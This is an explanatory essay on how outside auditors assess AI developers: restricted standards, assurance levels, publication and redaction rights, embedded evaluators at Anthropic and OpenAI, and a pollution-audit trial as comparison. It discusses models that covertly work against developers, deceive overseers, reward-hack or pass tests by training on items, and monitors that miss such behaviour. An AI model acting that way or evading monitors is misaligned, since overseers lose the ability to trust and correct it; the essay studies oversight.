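# Independence and information asymmetry in audits of AI developers when only the audited firm sees the standard

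## What is an audit of an AI developer, and who can know the standard?

An audit of an AI developer is an outside party's examination of the developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion for other people to rely on. Developers here are companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which train large general-purpose models. The criteria and the pass marks together form the standard. An auditor may publish the standard or show it only to the developer. A standard shown only to the developer is a restricted standard. Users, investors, insurers and legislators then learn that a company passed, but not what it had to do to pass. The developer can work towards meeting the criteria instead of making its systems safer, and the people who act on the result cannot tell whether the standard was a good one.

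On 29 September 2026, some of the largest AI companies committed in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to have outside auditors or evaluators assess their safeguards. Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who qualifies for this work or what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and has an interest in stricter rules. But Krywko, a journalist without that stake, had reported twelve days before the accord, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit entails. Until one exists, somebody has to write or choose the criteria for each audit, and it matters a good deal who else can read them.

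### Three parties and what each of them knows

The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), which sets out the international rules for assurance outside financial statements, describes a practitioner who gathers evidence and expresses a conclusion to raise the confidence of "the intended users other than the responsible party". The responsible party answers for the thing under examination. In an AI audit, the developer is the responsible party, the auditor is the practitioner, and the intended users are the relying public, meaning everyone who acts on the conclusion without having seen the evidence. ICAEW's *three party relationship*, guidance from a British accountancy body, says that either the responsible party or the users can hire the practitioner. In AI, the developer usually does the hiring, which affects the auditor's independence.

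The developer knows a great deal that the auditor does not, such as which models it has trained but never released and which internal tests went badly. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which examines nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, calls this a "perennial information problem". The auditor has to test the developer's claims using evidence obtained from the developer.

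Access remedies the information asymmetry, but partial access lets an auditor answer only some questions. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), an auditor who can read a developer's high-level policies but not its internal procedures, technical specifications and logs can assess what the safeguards are for, but not whether their design is adequate. The auditor also needs records of daily operation to see whether staff follow the written procedures. Most outside evaluators of AI have had much less access than this. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) observe in GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that these evaluators have mostly tested models before release through external interfaces, sending prompts and reading the answers.

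Another information asymmetry exists between the developer and auditor on one side and the public on the other. After an audit under a restricted standard, the developer and auditor know the criteria, the results and anything they disputed during the audit, while the public knows only the conclusion. ICAEW warns of a milder version in ordinary commerce: when a company puts an assurance report on its website, the report reaches readers who had no part in the engagement and may not understand its purpose. ICAEW also tells practitioners to accept such work only if they can identify a typical user, since otherwise they may be unable to decide whether the criteria are suitable. Suitability therefore depends on who the user is, but under a restricted standard that user cannot check whether the criteria are suitable.

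Publishing a standard lets outsiders find its flaws, though it doesn't guarantee that the standard is good. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes a 2021 New York City law that mandated audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope was apparently too narrow to change much about how employers behaved, and critics could reach that conclusion because the scope was public. Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits do not guarantee accountability, because other people have to understand and use the information that audits produce.

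### Four things an auditor can disclose or withhold

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot refuses hazardous requests, such as a request for help in making a nerve agent. The auditor sends the model 300 prompts, marks each answer as a refusal or a failure, and passes the model if it refuses at least 297 times. Even in a test this simple there are four separate things to publish or keep back:

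- The standard, which covers the kinds of request that count as hazardous, the pass mark of 297, and what counts as a refusal. (Does a stern warning followed by half the recipe count?)
- The audit procedure, meaning how the auditor chooses and words the prompts, how often each one goes to the model and with what settings, and who or what grades the answers.
- The test items, which are the 300 prompts themselves.
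- The findings, which could be anything from the bare word "pass" to all 300 answers with their grades.

Government evaluators make similar distinctions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published guidance called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under it, evaluators first set an objective and then a protocol, "the full set of operational procedures", which includes decisions about which test items to use. The guidance also gives the usual reason for keeping items private, which is that a model trained on the questions may score higher than it would on questions it has never seen.

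A standard can be public while the test items stay secret. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a working benchmark that resembles the 300-prompt test on a larger scale. Its publisher, the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent on their answers to hazardous prompts in 12 categories, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm. Anyone can read the assessment standard, which defines the hazards and explains how to judge answers. MLCommons has 12,000 practice prompts, a tenth of them public, but bases the official grade on another 12,000 that it keeps confidential. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has also started a programme that tests models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

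Test items are hard to keep hidden from the developer if the model runs on the developer's own computers, because every prompt the auditor sends arrives there. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore want companies to commit not to view, retain or train on test inputs and outputs without the auditor's consent. They also want auditors to work in secure environments where the developer cannot watch the test, and to plant "canary" data among the test items so that they can later detect whether a model was trained on those items.

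Charnock and colleagues distinguish four degrees of public disclosure of findings: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary report, and a detailed report. They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. Yet even a detailed report need not reveal the standard. An auditor could publish the score in every hazard category but omit the definition of a refusal, leaving readers unable to interpret the scores.

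### Three arrangements

An auditor can publish its standard, keep it secret, or share it only with the developer. This choice determines who can prepare for the test and who can judge whether the test was good.

| Arrangement | Who can prepare for the test | Who can judge whether it was a good test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard published to all | Any developer | Anyone with the expertise |
| Standard kept by the auditor alone | Nobody, at least the first time | The auditor |
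| Restricted standard | The audited developer | The audited developer and the auditor |

If the standard for the 300 prompts is published, the developer knows that it needs 297 refusals and which requests count. It can train the model accordingly, which may make the model safer or may be gaming, meaning that the measured result improves but the underlying property does not. The public knows the same rules and can work out what a pass shows. A model that complies with 3 per cent of hazardous requests would fail nine of the 300 prompts on average, and would reach 297 refusals only about one time in fifty. A pass is therefore decent evidence that the true rate is below 3 per cent, provided the prompts are a fair sample and the developer has not trained on them. Readers can also object to the rules themselves, such as a requirement that all prompts be in English. Taylor (2026) argues for this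 arrangement in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, calling for safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable".

If the auditor keeps the standard secret, the developer knows only that its model will be tested on hazardous requests. It cannot aim for 297 or exploit a lax definition of refusal, so the safest course is to make the model refuse every hazardous request. The public learns the verdict, but only the auditor can tell whether the test was too easy.

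This secrecy probably does not last. Charnock and colleagues assume that evaluators will share their full findings with the developer before publication, and Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors in the draft. Both are reasonable on grounds of fairness, but a developer that has read 300 graded answers can work out much of the standard from the grades. Unless the auditor then changes it, the secret standard will have become a restricted one by the second audit.

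Under a restricted standard, the developer can prepare exactly as well as if the auditor had published everything. The developer knows the pass mark and the definitions, though perhaps not the prompts, while the public knows only that the model passed. If the pass mark had been 240 refusals out of 300 hazardous requests, the model could have helped with 60 of them and the announcement would have read the same. Only the auditor and the developer would know the mark was low, and the developer has no reason to complain about an easy test.

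Brundage and colleagues note that in fields such as biosecurity, even the test questions and answer keys may contain information that should not circulate widely. That is a good reason to withhold test items, and sometimes detailed findings, but a much weaker reason to withhold a pass mark or the definition of a refusal, from which an attacker would learn very little.

### Frontier AI auditing and its levels of assurance

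Brundage and colleagues published the most developed proposal for how AI audits should work in January 2026. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require the auditor to have deep and secure access to non-public information. Frontier AI here means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true. Evaluation is broader and includes any measurement or analysis of a system or the organisation that runs it.

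By this definition, the 300-prompt test is one evaluation within an audit. The authors want auditors to examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. A favourable finding about the flagship chatbot can be correct but misleading if the company is also running a riskier model with fewer safeguards, a problem they call an abstraction error.

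Since audits differ in how much they can rule out, the authors propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. An audit at AAL-1, limited assurance, typically takes a few weeks and covers one system. The auditor sends prompts through the developer's interface, can switch some safety filters on and off, and sees a limited amount of internal information. The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and could not detect intentional concealment. The 300-prompt test fits this level and has the same weakness. The authors estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. They count a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by the non-profit evaluator METR among the first audits at this level.

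An audit at AAL-2, moderate assurance, takes months and relies mainly on direct evidence. Auditors interview staff, read internal safety documents, repeat a sample of the company's own tests, and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. They can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but they could still miss long-running concealment or an undisclosed training run. Such an audit costs an estimated $1 million or more.

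AAL-3, high assurance, would be a multi-year audit with full access to the models' internals and authority to investigate any system or decision. Someone other than the developer would have to fund it. Such an audit should expose most concealment, but a reader who believed the company would exploit any opening might still not rely on it when the stakes were very high. AAL-4, very high assurance, is for that reader. It borrows from arms control, using tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, and several audit teams that work independently of one another. It aims to rule out material deception even by a well-resourced company that intends to cheat.

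Brundage and colleagues judged that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was yet feasible, technically or organisationally. They thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but marked both dates as uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At either level, a developer that set out to deceive its auditor might well succeed.

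The levels grade how much an auditor can see of the developer. A higher level does not let the public see more of the audit. If a restricted standard were weak, an AAL-4 audit would establish with near certainty only that the company had met that weak standard. Under the proposal, the board, senior executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. Much of the standard might be public anyway, since auditors would be expected to draw criteria from regulations, international standards and companies' own commitments. Experts would write the criteria for newer risks that those sources don't cover. Nothing makes such criteria public by default, so restricted standards are probably most likely for those risks.

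## Who sees the standards, evidence and findings in AI audits today?

Anthropic, OpenAI and their evaluators have published no terms that describe an auditor showing its standard only to the developer. This is limited evidence that no such arrangement exists, because evaluators have not always been free to discuss their contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers, which treat both "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" and the tester's own work product as confidential. A tester who signed such an agreement could have worked to a restricted standard and been unable to say so without OpenAI's permission.

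It therefore makes sense to treat the restricted standard as a limiting case that real agreements approach to different degrees. Most of what developers withhold today is evidence. An evaluator announces the questions it will try to answer and later publishes its answers, but the developer can remove some of the material that would let readers check how the evaluator reached them.

Some of the most important questions also have no pass mark to publish. The 300-prompt test required 297 refusals, but there is no equivalent number for how sure an auditor must be that a model is not secretly working against its developer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make structured safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify.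 Cotra doubts that the field can develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgement. If that is right, evaluators are using their own judgement in place of a pass mark. Outsiders can assess that judgement only by looking at the evidence behind it, so withholding the evidence would do much the same damage as withholding the standard.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

The accord of 29 September 2026 contained four commitments and no dates. The dates came on 3 December, after a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to do:

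| What the company will do | By the end of |
| --- | --- |
| Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Announce a dated roadmap for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | January 2027 |

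The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The accord does not define independence, as Desai pointed out, and neither does the December list. A company that "hires" its auditor presumably also chooses and pays it. The list also contains no criteria for the audit and does not require companies to publish the result. Companies only have to announce their roadmaps.

The internal standards due in January could easily become restricted standards. Companies have to put them in place, but the list does not require companies to publish them. An auditor would be a natural choice to check whether a company meets its standards, and if the company kept them private, it would be audited against a restricted standard that it wrote itself. The timetable also lets a company hire its auditor a month before the standards have to exist, so the auditor could end up advising on standards that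 it later applies. Accountants call this a self-review threat because the auditor would be judging its own work.

The accord may demand so little that short pilots satisfy it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI presented the assessments it announced in November as meeting its commitments, though some last only weeks or months. Mowshowitz finds this claim plausible.

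California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, does not require developers to undergo an outside audit, but it does make part of the standard public. The largest developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how they use third parties to assess that risk. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and justify the removal, as far as those same concerns allow. The accord, by contrast, calls for an auditor but does not make any of the standard public.

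### The dispute over publication rights

Under the contracts that OpenAI excerpted in 2025, testers had to submit any research publication to the company for written approval. Outputs from unreleased models counted as confidential, as did anything a tester created or discovered by using those models. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several reports, including METR's on GPT-5, appeared after such a review. But the excerpts give testers no right to tell readers if OpenAI refused approval or asked for cuts.

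In September 2026 both leading companies promised much more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), these people said that both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One of them added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

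The companies' main concern was embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work inside a developer with some of the access its employees have. An embedded evaluator might see training methods that a competitor would want to copy, and might later work for that competitor. Reuters reported that two safeguards were under discussion. Company staff could observe the embedded teams, and a person embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time.

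The worry about leaks is reasonable, but both safeguards have drawbacks. An engineer will probably be less frank with an evaluator while a colleague listens. There are also few qualified evaluators, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, though it could presumably send different people to each.

Restrictions on publication raise a harder problem, because a company's secrets may be the facts a reader needs. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to judging a model's risk, and that this can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, both rivals and people trying to judge how soon a company will have a much more dangerous model would like to know how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Redacting that figure to keep it from rivals would also keep it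 from the public.

Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not describe all of its work with evaluators, according to Stan. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

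A week after Anthropic's reply, METR, which had worked with the company for at least a year, published a review under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that these terms let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. In practice METR may well have decided what to publish, as Anthropic said, but it would have had no contractual protection if Anthropic had disliked the result.

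Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, under which companies supposedly let evaluators publish confidential details without consent. That would be far more permissive than any terms METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have described for their own work. Some experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, developers could dictate how outsiders examine their systems. Different evaluators obtained different terms from the same two companies, which gives some support to that view.

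### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons for the arrangement. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It proposes instead to give evaluators deep access, including to documents the public cannot see, and to have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

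The two reasons for secrecy should be treated differently. Instructions for defeating a safeguard are dangerous whoever has them, and readers lose little without them. Commercial sensitivity covers much more information, and the company mostly decides what qualifies. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create any meaningful oversight.

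A company that gives up its veto over a review can still remove information from it. METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what it removed.

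In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays for this work, although Anthropic said when it announced the appointment that pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets that test depends on how much the contract matters to it, a question for the next section.

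Accenture also appears to be one of the new firms whose reports Anthropic reserves the right to approve. If so, readers should treat a favourable report from Accenture differently from one by METR, because Anthropic would have approved the text and a sharply critical draft might never have reached them. Anthropic argues, fairly, that newcomers could misunderstand its models, but a right to correct factual errors would deal with that without a right to approve the whole report.

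Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic by giving outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the access was considerably narrower than Altman had promised. Transluce, a non-profit research lab and one of the four assessors, wrote that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee.

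Each of the four has a separate subject:

| Assessor | What it examines | What it works from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, plus talks with researchers |
| Goodfire | How training runs are going, including their effect on alignment | The internal workings of models |
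| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | Saved versions of a model, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements, so its work is not really an audit. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Refusing that much money may be a sign of independence, but few people would want an auditor that its client has considered buying.

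Transluce has published the fullest terms. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site from early December. They will look at OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. They can read raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment.

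Of the arrangements at the two companies, this one probably comes closest to a restricted standard. OpenAI's internal tests are its criteria for deciding whether a model is well enough behaved, and they are not public. Transluce will read a selection of them and tell the public how good they are. That is much better than OpenAI alone vouching for them, because an outsider will have judged the standard itself. But readers will have to trust Transluce's description of the tests wherever OpenAI redacts the details.

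OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce otherwise keeps editorial control, and it can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. However, Transluce cannot publish any results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, although it will have access to at least one. The 2025 contracts contained a similar restriction. If Transluce found that a test worked on the released models but failed on the internal one, the public report could cover only the success. The contract would then cause the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues describe, in which a correct finding about one product misleads readers about the company.

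The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. The committee will therefore know whether the public report is fair, and readers have to hope that it would object if the report were not. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a published set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, so readers can compare the restrictions with an outside benchmark.

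### Apollo's terms

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI systems deceive their overseers, has sent a team of six to work within OpenAI for four months. It published its criteria beforehand. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), which appeared on 1 October, it set out four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently if it is to go on building frontier models safely:

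1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company's staff were using it.
4. The company would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

The pilot covers the same four subjects, so anyone can read what Apollo is looking for and object that something is missing. The claims don't specify how strong a test has to be or how reliably a monitor must catch subversive reasoning. Apollo will have to decide both during the work, and readers can judge its decisions only if the reports explain them.

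Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on tests, internal use and detectability. In each, Apollo is to state its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

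The ban on removing a finding because it is unfavourable may be hard to enforce. Most facts about how a company trains its models are confidential, so OpenAI could usually give confidentiality as its reason for removing one. Suppose Apollo found that one training method had rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. OpenAI could ask, on commercial grounds, for the description of the method to be removed. Apollo could still publish the conclusion and say that the main evidence for it was missing. Readers would know about the problem, but outside researchers could not check the diagnosis or look for the same fault elsewhere.

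Apollo also cannot publish information from its discussions with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks during a training run. Apollo can include the statement in its report if OpenAI attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for system logs that show the gap and use those instead. If it finds none, it has to leave the statement out, but it can tell readers that OpenAI declined an attestation and how that limits the conclusions.

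This rule is defensible, because engineers may misremember or know only part of the story, and a company can later be held to a formal statement. But the rule also lets the company decide which of its employees' remarks become evidence. The most useful remarks are those that contradict the official account, and a company will be least willing to attest to them. Apollo's access to logs therefore matters a great deal, and OpenAI decides how much access it has.

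Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's rights to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and describes them as essential to the pilot. These rights improve on the 2025 contracts. If OpenAI removed the worst evidence from a report, they would at least let readers distinguish it from a report on a company with nothing to hide, which might otherwise look the same.

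Readers cannot always tell how much the missing evidence should worry them. A notice that "redactions limited our conclusions on monitoring" could refer to evidence that was dull but commercially sensitive, or to evidence that was alarming. METR has a useful practice of stating whether redacted information was important to its conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that none of the additional redacted information was important, except where the report explicitly noted otherwise. Readers who trust METR's judgement of what is important therefore don't have to worry about harmless redactions.

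### How a developer can choose what an auditor sees

Publication rights help only with what the auditor has found. A developer can influence the findings much earlier by deciding which models, records and people the auditor can examine.

Suppose a company has carried out ten training runs, and in one of them the model learned to deceive its overseers. An auditor who picks three runs at random has a 30 per cent chance of including the bad one. If the company knows which run went wrong and picks the three itself, it can leave that run out. The auditor could then publish an accurate, unredacted report under a public standard and still miss the deception.

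METR's agreement with OpenAI reduces this risk but does not remove it. The first phase covers OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its performance. Specifying the largest run is better than letting OpenAI choose one, because it leaves the company less discretion and selects a run that is likely to matter. METR sets its own priorities and decides what to search for within that run, subject to the agreed access and resources. It might still miss a problem that arose only in a smaller run. The two parties have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

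Transluce starts with a selection of models and tests and can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant the requests. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This record could be as informative as the findings, because a reader who learns that OpenAI refused access to a particular test has a reason to ask about it. But an evaluator can only request things it knows or suspects exist, and the developer knows far more about what exists.

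OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest concerns. These are normal grounds for refusing someone access to a sensitive workplace, but a developer could also use them to keep out an especially persistent investigator. The published terms do not require OpenAI to explain a refusal publicly.

Narrow access can also leave an audit without a conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that limits on access might prevent Apollo from determining whether models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. The article says OpenAI narrowed the pilot, but Apollo Research had already mentioned "scoped rules of access" in November, so the article may be describing the original terms rather than a later cut. In either case,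 if Apollo cannot answer these questions, there is a danger that people will remember only that outsiders examined OpenAI's models.

### What METR read and the public did not

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best available source on what difference private evidence makes. Anthropic publishes the reports to argue that the risk from its models is acceptably low, and gives METR a fuller version.

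The earliest of the three reviews covered a section of the February 2026 report on whether Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that this risk was very low but found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Part of the evidence came from a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

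METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had had to rely on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had accumulated since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. If METR had announced only its verdict, readers would have learned that an outside evaluator agreed with Anthropic, but not that Anthropic's own argument had failed to convince it. METR published its original review, an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and an account of the differences, so that readers could see what the company had changed after reading the criticism.

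The August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is more elaborate. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) breaks the argument into eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. This partly addresses Cotra's complaint, because a reviewer can accept one claim and reject another.

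Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this section in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They had none of the employee-like access that Anthropic had announced five days earlier. Anthropic's comments led to minor wording changes and an improvement in methodology but did not change the conclusions.

Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had claimed. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher level of risk. Limited capabilities provide less reassurance with each more capable model,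 so the conclusion could stop being true within months even if Anthropic's safeguards did not get worse.

The internal report also contained examples, left out of the public version, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider relying on the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding the examples, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. Anthropic also let METR report how the examples had affected the reviewers' judgment. But under the terms of that review, Anthropic could have vetoed this warning, leaving the public with only the more flattering version.

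METR had much better access for its November review of the acceleration of AI research. Anthropic gave it extensive non-public data and the private version of the August report. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report, which also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's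 leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is 1.5 per cent less than 2, but it would also have been true of 1.3. Readers could not tell whether the figure was closer to 1.3 or to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic's thresholds, by contrast, are public. The August report includes a section on how the company had updated its threshold for the automation of AI research since the previous report, so outsiders can compare the old threshold with the new one and object if they think Anthropic has made it easier to meet. They still need METR to tell them how close Anthropic is to the threshold.

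## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their own embedded evaluators, and Anthropic pays at least one of them, Accenture. Companies in many other industries also hire their own auditors. The strongest evidence on how this affects audits comes from a two-year randomised trial with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Auditors reported pollution far more honestly when the factories no longer chose or paid them and someone checked their readings.

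### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollutants and reports the readings to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards were sensible on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

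Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant (most of the sample) cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were presumably making up readings.

The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and made four changes for the other 233, which they had selected at random:

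1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of doing the work.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings. These "backchecks" were unannounced and usually took place within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors by accuracy, as measured by the backchecks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

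Near the end of the trial, engineers backchecked some plants still audited under the old system. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. These plants' auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met it, and 73 per cent of their readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The engineers found only 19 per cent of plants in that band and 59 per cent over the limit. Auditors were apparently picking numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they looked odd.

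Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings across all pollutants falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading under the new one. The improvement therefore cannot have come only from better firms joining the trial.

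Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on reporting. The reduction was clear for water but not for air, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also had a large influence on the estimate, which fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings.

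Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from a truthful report. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. An AI developer that fails an audit under the voluntary White House accord faces no comparable penalty, so honest audits might change its behaviour less.

### Why the changes worked together

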